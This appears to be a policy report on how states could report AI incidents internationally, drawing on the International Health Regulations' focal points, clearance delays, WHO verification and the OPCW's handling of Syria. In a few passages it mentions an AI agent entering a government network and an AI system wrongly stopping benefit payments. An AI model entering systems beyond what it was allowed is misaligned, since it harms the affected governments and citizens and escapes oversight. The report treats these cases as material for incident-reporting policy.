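| 1. Did AI help to cause it? | Yes, with medium confidence | Only to be certain |
| 2. Is the system covered? | Yes | No |
| 3. Expert help with a weapon? | No sign of it | No |
| 3. Theft of a dangerous model's weights? | Unknown | Yes |
| 3. Developer unable to stop the system? | Unknown | Yes |
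| 4. Same cause as other recent incidents? | Unknown | Yes |
| 5. Recognised kind of harm? | Yes, financial loss | No |
| 5. Level 4 or 5? | Probably not | No |
| 6. Confirmed harm in two or more countries? | Unknown | Yes |
| 6. Still spreading? | Not at home; unknown abroad | Yes |
| 6. Could it spread across borders? | Unknown | Yes |
| 6. Does stopping it need action abroad? | Unknown | Yes |
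| 6. Is the harm irreversible? | Partly | No |
| 6. Can the state cope with it? | Probably not | No |
| 7. Permanent damage with consequences abroad? | Unlikely | No |
| 8. Severe harm narrowly avoided? | No, the harm happened | No |
| 8. Could other systems have the same fault? | Unknown | Yes |

The focal point cannot answer eight of these 17 questions without information from the developer. If it treated each "unknown" as a "no", it would discard the incident, and no international action would follow. But if the developer disclosed records showing that the same fault had stopped payments in two neighbouring countries, the incident would escalate at criterion 6 to a full international response.

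The framework partly allows for such doubt. An incident stays in the process when the role of AI is uncertain, and officials should assume the worst about damage that may be irreversible. Gomez and colleagues also list a lack of information or national capacity as grounds for an alert, which would be sensible here. But the written rule for criterion 6 does not specify what happens if a state cannot cope, and most of the other questions accept only "yes" or "no". The framework assumes that developers or public databases will usually identify incidents, so a ministry with no access to the logs is not its typical user.

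The severity scale can also understate harm in poor countries. The missing payments total $1.2 million, which may look moderate on a scale that measures financial loss, although some families might have nothing else to live on. Gomez and colleagues found that no existing framework adjusts severity for vulnerable victims, and they recommend adding this adjustment. Without it, an incident in a low-income state would have to be a much larger disaster than one in a rich state to reach the same level of financial loss.

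### Short lists and open questions

Short lists are easier to put into practice than criteria that require judgment. In a 2009 survey of American jurisdictions, more than 90% required suspected and probable cases of the four diseases on WHO's fixed list to be reported within 24 hours, according to *Capacity of Public Health Surveillance to Comply with Revised International Health Regulations*. Only 25% reported using WHO's flowchart for risk assessments. The comparison is imperfect because these were mostly state health departments, which report to the federal government, not WHO. Still, a health department can turn a disease name into a rule for doctors much more easily than it can teach them to judge what is "unexpected".

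A list removes the need for judgement only if somebody can recognise what is on it. Rodier and colleagues point out that states need adequate laboratories to identify the listed diseases. The equivalent list for AI is criterion 3, which covers events that a low-capacity state could rarely detect by itself, so it is a good basis for developers' duties but a poor one for the state's.

A low-capacity state would do better with a list of events that its own officials can see. For example, it might have to report whenever an AI system wrongly stops payments to more than 1% of the people who depend on them, or when a company admits that its agent entered a government network. The benefits case would qualify, since 15% of households went unpaid. Thresholds based on shares of people would also avoid the bias of a scale based on money. The numbers would need testing, because a low threshold could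 overwhelm a small office with routine software faults.

Any list will miss something, as the 1969 health rules missed SARS, so the open questions are still necessary. The rule about two "yes" answers suits a small office because it works with incomplete information. An AI version should keep that rule and add "unknown" as an answer. If the risk of spread is unknown, the office should file a provisional report. The central body could then ask the developer directly, and would be more likely than a welfare ministry to get a prompt reply.

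## Clearance, delay and withholding inside government

An official who decides that an event is notifiable may still need permission to report it. Packer and colleagues surveyed IHR focal points in late 2019 and found that more than 35% had to clear notifications with other ministries before sending them to WHO. An AI focal point would probably need at least as many approvals, because one AI incident can involve a welfare ministry, a security agency and a foreign company.

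### How clearance works

*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) combines the survey results with 25 in-depth interviews and describes two kinds of check. Some ministries review the information and documents for accuracy, while other departments consider how the notification might harm the country. Many of the officials who approve notifications do not know the IHR well, so a focal point may have to explain the duty to report before getting permission to fulfil it.

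Checking a notification for accuracy can improve it, but is rarely a good reason to hold it back, since a state can send WHO corrections and further details later. Checking the consequences of notifying is harder to justify, because the IHR contain no exception for events that would be damaging to admit.

Clearance can be quick, since the British protocol fits it within the 24-hour limit. But that protocol requires only one approval, from a ministry that already deals with disease.

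Delays add up when several ministries must clear a report in turn. In the earlier example of the unpaid benefits, suppose the focal point has a provisional report ready on a Thursday afternoon. The welfare ministry checks the number of households, the finance ministry checks the losses, and the foreign ministry considers how the supplier's home government will react. If each takes one working day, the report leaves on Tuesday, five days after it was ready, whereas it would leave on Friday if all three reviewed it that day. Either process would take longer if a minister were travelling and had nobody authorised to sign.

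The IHR deadline may not capture this kind of delay. A government could treat clearance as part of the assessment, take a week over it, and still say it had reported on time. In 2016, a WHO-appointed committee reviewing the IHR after the West African Ebola epidemic observed that an assessment might take days, depending partly on how senior the focal point was.

### The 2019 survey

Packer and colleagues invited all 196 focal points to answer 56 questions in October and November 2019. They received 121 replies (62%), of which 105 were complete. Each office either chose a member of staff to answer or answered as a group.

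Of the respondents, 59% had worked at their focal point for at least five years, and 93% said they were mostly or entirely familiar with its mandatory functions. But only 55% believed that most or all of the relevant colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to work with the focal point. Nearly 10% said they lacked access to the ministries and decision-makers they needed.

More than 10% of the offices were in countries with no system for keeping the focal point reachable at all times, which the IHR require, and about 17% lacked adequate information technology.

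The researchers also asked how much each of 11 factors affected the timely notification of an event. The table shows ten of them.

| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Concern about how WHO will use the information | 53% |
| Uncertainty over how to report an event | 53% |
| Concern about confidentiality | 45% |
| The focal point's lack of authority to notify WHO | 41% |
| Political challenges | 41% |
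| Possible damage to the country's public image | 40% |
| Too little money | 34% |
| Possible damage to tourism or trade | 33% |
| Too few staff | 31% |
| Weak surveillance or detection | 31% |

Respondents chose concerns about the use of information, authority and politics more often than shortages of money or staff. This suggests that more funding would not necessarily make an office faster. However, staff in an office with weak surveillance do not know which events they have missed, so respondents may have underestimated the effect of weak surveillance.

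The percentages also do not show how often each problem delayed a real report. While 53% cited uncertainty about how to report, only 4% said they did not know how to contact WHO's regional office. Some respondents may have rated how much a factor could matter in principle, or they may have known whom to call but not what the report should contain.

The answers about speed are also difficult to interpret. When asked how soon they usually notified WHO after determining that an event was notifiable, 69% of the offices said within 24 to 48 hours and 28% said 48 to 72 hours. The legal limit is 24 hours from the assessment, so if the answers are taken literally, nearly all of these offices usually report late. Some may have included the 48 hours that the IHR allow for the assessment itself, in which case many were on time.

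### What the answers may hide

If 35% of the 121 responding states needed clearance from other ministries, that is about 42 states. About 18 other respondents had never reported an event and did not say whether they needed clearance, and 75 states did not take part. The share among all 196 states could therefore be anywhere from 21% to 69%.

The real figure is probably higher than 35%. An office that needs permission to write to WHO may also need permission to answer a survey that WHO commissioned, and an office with one overworked official may not have time to answer 56 questions. Packer and colleagues acknowledge that the offices that replied may differ systematically from those that did not.

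They also warn that respondents may have given the answers they thought they should give, even though the survey was anonymous. WHO's regional offices had told the focal points to expect the survey, and WHO staff had commented on the questions. An official might hesitate to admit breaking a rule to researchers working with the organisation that administers it.

Only 5% of respondents said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a potential emergency. One gave "maybe fear of its impact" as the reason. Others said that the outbreak was local and had no risk of spreading abroad, that a decision instrument was applied too late, or that the infected people had already gone home to another country.

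The question was about the focal point's own decisions, though, and in many states other people decide. If a minister stopped a report, the office could truthfully answer that it had never chosen to withhold one. If a hospital or another ministry kept an event to itself, the office might not know about it. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of intentional non-compliance, but interviews with focal points are a poor way to detect it at higher levels of government.

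### Four reviews with the same complaint

Committees reviewing the IHR found in 2011, 2014, 2016 and 2021 that focal points lacked authority. The 2011 committee noted that some countries seemed to have a high threshold for notification. The 2016 committee heard consistently from states and WHO offices that many focal points lacked the authority, training and resources to do their job. In January 2021, the chair of the committee on COVID-19 said that focal points' "limited authority and status often lead to delays in notification", and called for national laws to strengthen them where necessary.

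The 2016 committee added that people often mistake the focal point for one person. An office that does consist of one person has little influence over a reluctant ministry, because a junior official who disagrees with a minister's adviser has no director to take up the case. Wilson and colleagues also found that staff turnover and absences made it hard to keep the work going, so a successor may have to rebuild contacts in every ministry that gives clearance.

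In 2016, 194 of the 196 focal points were in health bodies. This is sensible for disease, but the committee found that it often led to poor cooperation with sectors such as food and agriculture. No part of government is as obvious a choice for AI, and a focal point in a digital ministry might have no authority over the hospitals, banks or police forces whose AI systems failed.

Some reports are late mainly because of slow detection rather than slow clearance. In Guinea, the head of a local health post told district officials about five suspicious deaths on 24 January 2014. A medical team visited three days later, and its samples suggested cholera. Further deaths went unreported, and the disease reached the capital undetected by national surveillance. A laboratory in France confirmed Ebola on 22 March, and the national authorities alerted WHO the same day. The eight-week delay between the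 first local report and that alert was mostly a failure of detection, which faster clearance would not have fixed.

The 2016 committee also considered focal points one of the parts of the IHR that worked well, and an important source of early warnings to WHO. It criticized how little power governments had given them, but didn't propose replacing them.

### Why a government may hold back

A report can cost a country money within days. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, hotels in China lost 80% of their guests, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. The article cites an estimate that the outbreak cost the world economy $40 billion. It also describes a steep fall in tourism throughout Africa after the West African Ebola epidemic, including in countries with no cases.

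Some of these losses come from government restrictions, but others come from travellers and companies changing their own plans. A rule against unnecessary border closures would therefore remove only part of a government's reason to stay silent. Much of the damage comes from the disease itself, however, and silence may make that worse. The choice is harder than it looks in hindsight because the losses from reporting are immediate and fairly certain, whereas an unreported outbreak might fade by itself.

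Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, point out that reporting an outbreak can bring trade and travel restrictions but also medical help, including vaccines. A low-capacity state is likely to value that help more than a rich state, since it has fewer doctors and laboratories. But it may also lose more from the restrictions if its economy depends on tourism.

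Devex's *How should the world be warned of global health emergencies* notes that the International Health Regulations (IHR) contain no penalty for failing to report, so the law adds little pressure either to report or to withhold.

Confidentiality is a separate worry, because a government that reports early gives up control over when the news comes out. WHO may use a notification to verify and assess the event and to offer help, but it generally may not share the information with other states until it declares an emergency or another listed condition applies. Even so, 45% of the survey's respondents named confidentiality as a factor in timely notification. They may doubt that WHO will keep the information confidential, or they may expect a serious event to meet one of the conditions for release.

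### Punished for reporting: Ebola and Omicron

The IHR let states go beyond WHO's advice on travel and trade, but a measure must have a scientific basis and be no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives. States that significantly interfere with international traffic must tell WHO within 48 hours and explain why, but the 2016 committee found that very few did.

WHO had advised against any general ban on travel or trade with the countries affected by Ebola, but by April 2015 it had recorded 570 reports or rumours of travel measures, involving 69 countries. Most were harmless, such as temperature checks. WHO followed up 100 of them and judged that 41 interfered with travel or transport, for example through cancelled flights, refused visas or closed borders. When it asked states to verify measures that seemed excessive, only 40% replied. When asked for their reasons, some states said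 that their measures were not "health-related" and so fell outside the IHR.

Most of the countries with disruptive measures were in Africa and Central America, so rich states were not the only ones shutting out poor ones. The number of travel measures rose sharply after WHO declared an international emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea's first alert. A focal point therefore has reason to worry about what WHO will do with its information.

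South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and some countries imposed travel bans less than a day after its authorities had confirmed the variant, according to BusinessLIVE's *SA wants countries to reconsider travel bans over Omicron variant* (2021). The government said its immediate concern was the damage to families, tourism and business (TimesLIVE's *Travel bans punish SA for its excellent science, says international relations* (2021)). The foreign ministry (DIRCO) called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing" in its statement *South Africa's response to travel restrictions imposed by several countries*. It added that countries which had found new variants in people with no recent links to southern Africa had been treated very differently.

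Later data support part of this complaint. At least 23 countries had travel restrictions in place on 26 November, the day WHO classified Omicron as a variant of concern. By then, health workers in 38 countries had collected samples containing the variant, but only three of those countries had publicly shared any of its genetic sequences (*Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data*). Many of the other 35 had probably not sequenced their samples yet, so they were not necessarily withholding data. But the bans targeted the region that had identified the variant first, even though it was already on five continents.

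*Omicron*, an article about the variant's discovery, reports that the United Kingdom was the first country to ban flights. The UK lifted the ban on 15 December, when Omicron was already the dominant variant in Britain. The ban failed to keep the variant out, though it may have slowed its arrival.

Some researchers contrast this with China, which withheld data on SARS in 2002. *Data sharing*, an article about research on long COVID, says that other countries criticised China severely but did not ban travel. The contrast is too simple, because withholding the data delayed China's losses but did not prevent them. Tourism in China collapsed in 2003, and researchers have given WHO's travel restrictions as one of the reasons.

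The two episodes are good evidence that states are punished for reporting outbreaks, but weaker evidence that they respond by hiding the next one, since South Africa reported quickly. Many people feared that the Omicron travel bans would discourage other countries from reporting, but a government that kept quiet for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

The reporting state's interests also conflict with those of its neighbours. Other governments want an early warning so that they can act on it, and a travel ban is one of the quickest ways to act. Closing a border for two weeks while learning more may be reasonable for the government that does it, but if enough governments do so, the next warning may come later.

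Proposals to change the incentives have mostly involved money. A panel that assessed the Ebola response suggested insurance that would pay out to a country whose economy suffered. The 2016 committee saw promise in this and in linking prompt reports to extra technical or financial help. It also warned that insurance might lead some governments to invest less in detecting and controlling outbreaks.

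### The National IHR Authority

The 2024 amendments added a coordinating body, the National IHR Authority, partly in response to weak coordination inside governments. The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The start date was a year later for Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia, which had rejected an earlier change to the timetable. Eleven states rejected the amendments. Seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) did so because they needed their parliaments' approval first, and they intend to withdraw their rejections once they have it. The other four (Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States) seem to have had political reasons.

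None of the eleven states that formally rejected the amendments is in Africa, and the African group spoke in favour of the amendments when states adopted them. Formal rejection is therefore not the main obstacle in most low-capacity states.

The new Article 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), requires states to take measures to put the Authority into practice, including changes to their laws or administrative arrangements "as appropriate". It does not authorise the focal point to notify WHO without clearance, and it sets no time limit for other ministries to respond.

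The Authority's effect on clearance will depend largely on where a government places it. If it is close to the head of government, it could settle the clearance procedure in advance, so that the focal point does not have to negotiate during an emergency. If it is an extra layer above the focal point, it could become another office that must approve each report. A small health ministry may simply give the Authority's role to the same two officials who already serve as the focal point.

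The reform that created the new Authorities is little more than a year old, and predictions about its effects differ. *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis that called the Authorities potentially transformative for focal points with too little power. *The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations*, a paper on sub-Saharan Africa, predicts that outside evaluators will start looking for a coordinating body with a legal basis, whereas they used to check whether meetings took place. This would put useful pressure on governments, which can hold meetings without giving anybody the power to decide. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, see value in making one body clearly responsible for a country's preparations, but note that other commentators consider it redundant.

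The amendments do much less about the motives for withholding. Phelan and Gostin point out that the duty to notify has not changed, and that the new text does not address how travel restrictions discourage prompt reporting. During the negotiations, an expert committee had recommended changing those incentives. States agreed only that WHO's recommendations should consider the need to keep health workers and supplies moving, and that its Director-General could help countries discuss a disputed restriction.

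Two other changes could add to governments' worries about notifying WHO. WHO must now immediately pass a notification on to any other international organisation whose field it concerns. If a state refuses WHO's offer to help assess an event and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, where the old text said "may". Both changes help the countries that need the warning, but they also allow information to be shared more widely, and more than half of the survey's respondents already named concern about how WHO uses information as a factor in timely notification.

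### Which motives carry over to AI

There is no network of AI focal points to survey, so the comparison below is a judgement about which motives would matter to a low-capacity state that mostly uses foreign AI systems.

| Motive for holding back | In a disease outbreak | In an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Tourism and travel | Visitors stay away and borders close | Very weak, because a visitor cannot carry a software fault home |
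| Trade | Other countries restrict the state's exports | Weak, unless the state hosts the developer |
| Reputation | The country looks like a source of infection | Strong if the government bought or ran the system |
| Investment | Investors may wait until the outbreak ends | Strong if the state is trying to attract data centres or AI companies |
| Dependence on a foreign supplier | Uncommon | Strong if public services run on the supplier's system |
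| Security secrecy | Mostly limited to suspected deliberate releases | Strong if the report would reveal a weakness or a military use |

The fear of closed borders mostly does not apply to AI incidents. Other governments might respond to an incident by banning the AI system involved, but the losses would fall mainly on its developer and the developer's home country. A state that hosts a major AI developer would therefore be in a position like South Africa's in 2021, while a state that imports its AI systems usually would not.

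A state that imports AI may even benefit from reporting an incident, as Australia did after disclosing the Medicare breach. A smaller country might get less help from the developer, but it would lose little tourism by reporting.

Dependence on a supplier could be a more serious obstacle. Suppose a government pays its teachers through a system built on one foreign company's model. If the government reported a fault to an international body, the company might end a discount, provide less technical support or decline to renew the contract. The finance ministry could worry about this even if the company made no threat. The contract might also forbid the government to disclose how the system failed. A rich country can switch suppliers more easily and has lawyers who can negotiate such a clause out of the contract.

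Governments may also withhold incident reports to avoid deterring companies that have not yet invested. A ministry negotiating for a data centre may not want to make public that an AI system has just disrupted the country's hospitals. Commercial priorities already affect AI policy in richer countries, as the Canadian expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues suggested.

Security is the best-justified motive for withholding information about an incident. If an AI agent has entered a government network through an unpatched flaw, a detailed report could help the next attacker. The security agency would then have good reason to delay the technical details, but much less reason to delay reporting that an incident has happened. Clearance rules could let a short first notice go out while the agency reviews the details. This would not help if the system belonged to the armed forces, because many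 governments would refuse to acknowledge the incident at all.

AI incident reporting also creates a conflict of interest that is less common in health reporting. A health ministry seldom causes the outbreak it reports, but a welfare ministry may have chosen, paid for and publicly praised the AI system that stopped 60,000 benefit payments. If that ministry must clear the report, it will be judging its own mistake. It should check the facts, since its staff know the payment records best, but another office should decide whether to release the report.

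## What happens when a state does not report

Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), WHO can learn of an event from other sources and ask the state about it if the focal point does not report it, whether because a minister has stopped the report or because nobody in the office has heard of the event. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the OPCW compares a state's declaration with what its inspectors find. AI has no equivalent of either mechanism.

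### How WHO can act without a notification

Articles 9 to 11 of the IHR set out what WHO may do:

1. WHO may consider reports from any source, such as a newspaper, a laboratory or another government.
2. Before acting on such a report, it must consult the state where the event seems to be happening and try to verify the report.
3. WHO offers to help the state assess the event. If the state refuses and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.
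4. If other information about the event is already public and people need a reliable account, WHO may also inform the public.

The confidentiality rules that protect a state's own notification do not cover unofficial reports in the same way. A government that stays silent may therefore have less control over the news than one that reports, so governments have a modest reason to report first.

The backup has two large gaps: WHO can ask only about events somebody has already mentioned, and it cannot send investigators into a country without the government's consent.

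### The COVID-19 alert, 26 December 2019 to 11 January 2020

*Report of the Review Committee* (WHO, 2021), a review of the IHR, and *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021) both examine how the world learned of COVID-19. The table gives the main events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 December | A doctor at a Wuhan hospital sees an elderly couple with unusual pneumonia and reports it the next day |
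| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | The commission publishes a bulletin; WHO's China office notices it, and news reports alert WHO's headquarters |
| 1 January | WHO asks China for information; by now Taiwan and Hong Kong have said they will screen travellers |
| 2 January | The Wuhan Institute of Virology has sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus |
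| 3 January | Chinese officials brief WHO |
| 4 January | WHO mentions the cases on Twitter |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments through its secure website and publishes its first notice |
| 9 January | WHO reports that Chinese investigators have identified a new coronavirus |
| 11 January | Researchers worldwide can see a draft of the genome |

WHO first learned of the outbreak from a public bulletin and the press, not from China's focal point. The backup worked, in that WHO noticed and asked about it within about a day, but only because a city health commission had posted a notice online. On 30 December, the commission had sent its warnings only to hospitals. If it had published nothing after that, WHO might have had nothing to ask about until someone leaked the warnings.

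Ten days passed between the doctor's first suspicion and WHO's alert to all governments. The first five passed inside China, before the bulletin. The other five passed while WHO made its request, China answered and WHO prepared the alert. Governments that read the news themselves did not have to wait for the alert. Thailand, for example, had activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January. A ministry with nobody to monitor the foreign press would probably have learned of the outbreak from WHO's alert on 5 January.

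The rules give a state 24 hours to reply to a request or acknowledge it. The Independent Panel mentions no answer from China before the briefing on 3 January, two days after the request, so China missed the deadline unless it sent an earlier acknowledgement. The genome took longer still, with the draft published nine days after a nearly complete sequence was available in Wuhan.

The two inquiries disagree about how far the rules were to blame. The Review Committee considered much of the IHR sound but criticised how states had applied them. The Independent Panel called the IHR a "conservative instrument" that constrains rapid action, and found some of the duties to share information too vague. It also thought WHO should have assumed from the start that the virus might spread between people. Its interim report found that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully,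 according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*, and that WHO was too slow and had too little authority over states, according to Health Policy Watch's *Lacking Resources & Authority, WHO Was Too Slow To Act Against COVID-19*.

Both views fit parts of the timeline. A stricter deadline would not have shortened the first five days, because WHO did not yet know there was anything to ask about. A rule letting WHO publish an unverified alert could have shortened the next five, but it would also lead to more false alarms.

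### How Europe's first cases became known

The Review Committee also traced how the first COVID-19 case came to light in the 55 states of WHO's European Region:

- 20 through the European Union's own early warning system
- 12 from the state's focal point
- 12 from government websites
- 10 after WHO sent a verification request

These four routes account for 54 of the 55 states. Only 12 focal points (22%) told WHO without a reminder, although every government in Europe knew by then that WHO wanted to hear about such cases. Another ten did so after WHO asked, so this backup raised the number of first cases that WHO learned of directly from states from 12 to 22.

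States that did not report through a focal point may have disclosed their cases elsewhere, so the low figure for focal points does not mean that they hid them. An EU member that had entered a case in the EU's system may have seen no need to report it again, and a ministry may have announced a case on its website. Officials seem to have used the channel they knew best. This is a reason for a central body to connect to regional channels, so that an office has to send each report only once.

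Europe is a favourable case, though. Most of its governments publish health news quickly and in languages that WHO staff can read or software can translate, and 27 European states belong to the EU's system, which has its own legal duties. Without that system and the government websites, WHO would have had to find another source for 32 first cases. A region of low-capacity states might have neither a regional system nor such websites.

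### Verification requests in the Western Pacific

Verification requests are rarely studied because most are private emails. The best record is in *Public health event communication under the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Li and Li, 2019), which reviews more than 34,000 emails from September 2006 to January 2017 in the mailbox of WHO's Western Pacific office. The emails cover 27 states, from China and Japan to very small Pacific islands.

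The office received 89 notifications of potential emergencies, and every state except Tuvalu sent at least one. It made only 13 verification requests. The mailbox contains evidence that the focal point responded within 24 hours to eight of them (62%). With so few requests, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

The true number of requests was probably higher. In countries with a WHO office, its staff often checked rumours in person or through their own contacts, and those exchanges were not recorded in the regional mailbox. Some emails were also lost. The five requests without a prompt answer may therefore include some that the state answered another way. Even so, if every reply is expected within a day, there should be a reliable record of whether it arrived.

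WHO's local offices give it a considerable advantage that an AI body would lack at first. Their staff know which official to ring, and can ask informally before a formal request puts the government on the defensive. An AI body with a single headquarters would have to rely on emailing the focal point, which in low-capacity states is the office most likely to be short of staff. In 2008, WHO's Western Pacific office ran its first drill, in which it asked states to verify an invented outbreak, and it could reach only 19 of the 27 focal points by email. From 2011 onwards it could reach more than 95%.

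Focal points also check on one another. Li and Li counted 36 requests for information from one focal point to another, usually to verify a press report or follow up an alert, and 42 from focal points to WHO. A small state can therefore benefit from a neighbour that monitors the news more closely.

The same record contains a much faster alert from China than the one in 2020. A laboratory there confirmed the first human cases of H7N9 bird flu on 31 March 2013. China notified WHO the next day, and WHO told all focal points the same day. One difference is that new subtypes of human influenza are on the IHR's fixed list, so officials did not have to judge whether to report once they had the laboratory result, whereas in December 2019 they had a pneumonia with no known cause. Almost half of the region's notifications (43 of 89) concerned new influenza viruses, which suggests that offices find it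 easiest to report events that are on a list.

### Are unofficial sources faster?

The backup is useful only if other sources sometimes know about an incident before the government reports it. Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, using outbreaks that WHO had published between 1996 and 2009. Of the 266 outbreaks with usable dates, governments were the first to make 163 public, and non-governmental sources such as the press, individuals and charities were first with the other 103 (39%).

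Outbreaks that non-governmental sources reported first became public a median of 23 days after they began, compared with 33 days for those that governments reported first. The difference was not statistically significant, and because the two groups contain different outbreaks, it does not show how much earlier non-governmental sources reported any particular outbreak. After adjustment for region and period, outbreaks first reported by non-governmental sources became public about 5% faster, with an uncertainty range from 23% faster to 18% slower. Mondor and colleagues think the study was too small to detect a real effect, which is possible, but the results are also consistent with little difference.

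Governments became faster by about 6% a year during the period, and by 2012 the gap was small. In *Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity*, Bahk, Scales and colleagues (2015) studied 111 outbreaks from the second half of that year using HealthMap, a website that collects official and unofficial reports. This time the researchers compared an official and an unofficial report of the same outbreak. Unofficial sources were first in 70% of cases, but the official report followed a median of only 1.26 days later. The two reports contained the same information in 61% of cases. Where the official report contained more, it came almost a week later.

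They found no sign that officials took longer to report more severe diseases. That is mildly reassuring about the motives for withholding, but their sample was drawn from outbreaks that a government had announced online, so it missed the worst cases, which governments never admitted. Mondor and colleagues' sample has a similar limit because it was drawn from outbreaks that WHO had published. Neither study can be used to estimate how many outbreaks nobody reported.

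For low-capacity states, the gaps in unofficial coverage matter more than the difference in speed. Bahk and colleagues started with 170 official reports and could not find 59 of them (35%) in the unofficial sources. HealthMap searched in 15 languages, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Official and unofficial sources therefore miss different outbreaks, and a central body that read only the press would have missed many that ministries had announced.

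The other detail appears when the outbreaks studied by Mondor and colleagues are divided by WHO region.

| WHO region | Outbreaks | First reported by a non-governmental source |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Mediterranean | 33 | 27% |
| Africa | 126 | 33% |
| Europe | 20 | 45% |
| Americas | 25 | 48% |
| Western Pacific | 43 | 49% |
| South-East Asia | 19 | 58% |

Non-governmental sources were the first to report 31% of outbreaks in Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean, compared with 50% in the other four regions. The lower share is more likely due to fewer journalists and doctors there publishing where the monitors could see their work than to quick government reporting, since African governments took a median of 37 days. If so, this backup to government reporting was weaker than average in Africa, the region with the most outbreaks in the sample.

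### Syria's incomplete declaration

A state can also submit an incomplete report. Syria joined the CWC in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries helped destroy the declared chemicals. But the OPCW's Secretariat, its permanent staff, soon found gaps and contradictions in the declaration. The Secretariat has raised 26 issues since 2014 and had resolved only seven of them by May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

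Questions from the Secretariat led Syria to make some corrections. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times by October 2024, each time admitting to something it had left out. Pressure from other states achieved less. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues, and Syria did neither. The following April the CWC's members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, but its declaration remained incomplete.

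The situation changed when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of documents. The Secretariat now believes more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and by May 2026 it had visited over 20 places. That month its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, which the UN's disarmament chief called a "momentous discovery" (UN Geneva (2026)).

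Syria amended its declaration again on 15 June 2026 and regained its rights on 9 July, although 19 issues were still open (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the undeclared bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect the declaration to ever be completely accurate (Arms Control Today, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*).

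The Secretariat rightly doubted Syria's declaration for 12 years but could not correct it alone. Its doubts were still useful, because other governments knew not to rely on it. Under the IHR, too, a central body may be able to warn that a state's account is unreliable long before it can find out what happened.

Syria's old government was unwilling to declare its chemical weapons. The new one cooperates, but the OPCW has listed the equipment, expertise and training the government still needs to reach the sites safely and destroy what is there. In one case, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before anyone could account for them, and the army opened an investigation.

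In August 2025 the inspectors took samples from decayed barrels buried in the ground, and laboratories could still identify a chemical warfare agent. Evidence of an AI incident may not last as long. A company can routinely delete its logs after a few months, so a central body that doubted a report would need to ask almost at once for the records to be kept.

### What could serve as a backup for AI

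Four existing sources could tell a central body about an AI incident that a state had not reported.

Incident databases resemble the press monitoring that WHO uses. They are public and cheap to search, and a central body could start using them immediately. They would provide leads mostly from places that the media already cover well.

**Developers' disclosures** are the most promising source for incidents that leave little trace where they happen. The Medicare portal breach came to light because OpenAI decided to look and then to disclose what it found, so the discovery did not depend on Australia's capacity. If a developer does neither, every country its system has affected may stay uninformed, including those with excellent focal points.

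**Independent evaluators**, who test what models can do, have revealed some recent incidents, as GovAI found. They could warn of a dangerous fault in a widely used model. But they mostly study models rather than the places where people use them, so they would be unlikely to learn that one ministry's payment system had failed. Some also need the developer's permission to see unreleased models or internal records, which makes them less independent than they appear.

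CERTs abroad could help, but mainly with cyberattacks. A CERT investigating an intrusion in its own country may find signs that the same attacker has entered networks elsewhere, and it can already warn the CERT there through FIRST or APCERT.

Nobody has the task of gathering leads from these sources and asking the state to confirm them, as WHO does for health. A state's answer would also be less informative than it is in health. If an AI body had asked Australia in July 2026 whether an AI agent had entered a government website, officials would have truthfully answered that they knew of no such event. When a health ministry denies an outbreak, WHO can at least ask what its laboratories have tested. A focal point that cannot see the developer's logs may have nothing to check, so the central body should record its answer as "not known" unless the focal point can explain how it checked.

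### How much a second route adds

The following figures are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that a state already has a focal point with legal powers, which leaves five steps for a report to pass, from detection to sending. If each step works 80% of the time, independently of the others, the share of events that reach the central body is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

Now add a second route, such as press monitoring or developers' disclosures, that brings half of all events to the central body's attention. If it works independently of the first, it catches half of the 67% that the focal point misses:

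0.33 + (0.67 × 0.5) ≈ 0.66, or 66%.

The second route doubles the share, which is more than most improvements to the office would do. Raising one of the five steps from 80% to 100%, for example, would increase the first route's share only from 33% to 41%.

The central body may still need the state to confirm what it has heard. If focal points answered 62% of these requests within a day, as the Western Pacific record suggests, only 31% of events would arrive by the second route and get a prompt answer, and the total would fall to about 53%.

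The total depends on whether the two routes find events independently. If the second route found every event that the focal point reported, the total would be 50%, because the focal point would add nothing. If the two routes never found the same event, the total would be 83%. The real figure for a network would lie between these two, and it could differ greatly from state to state.

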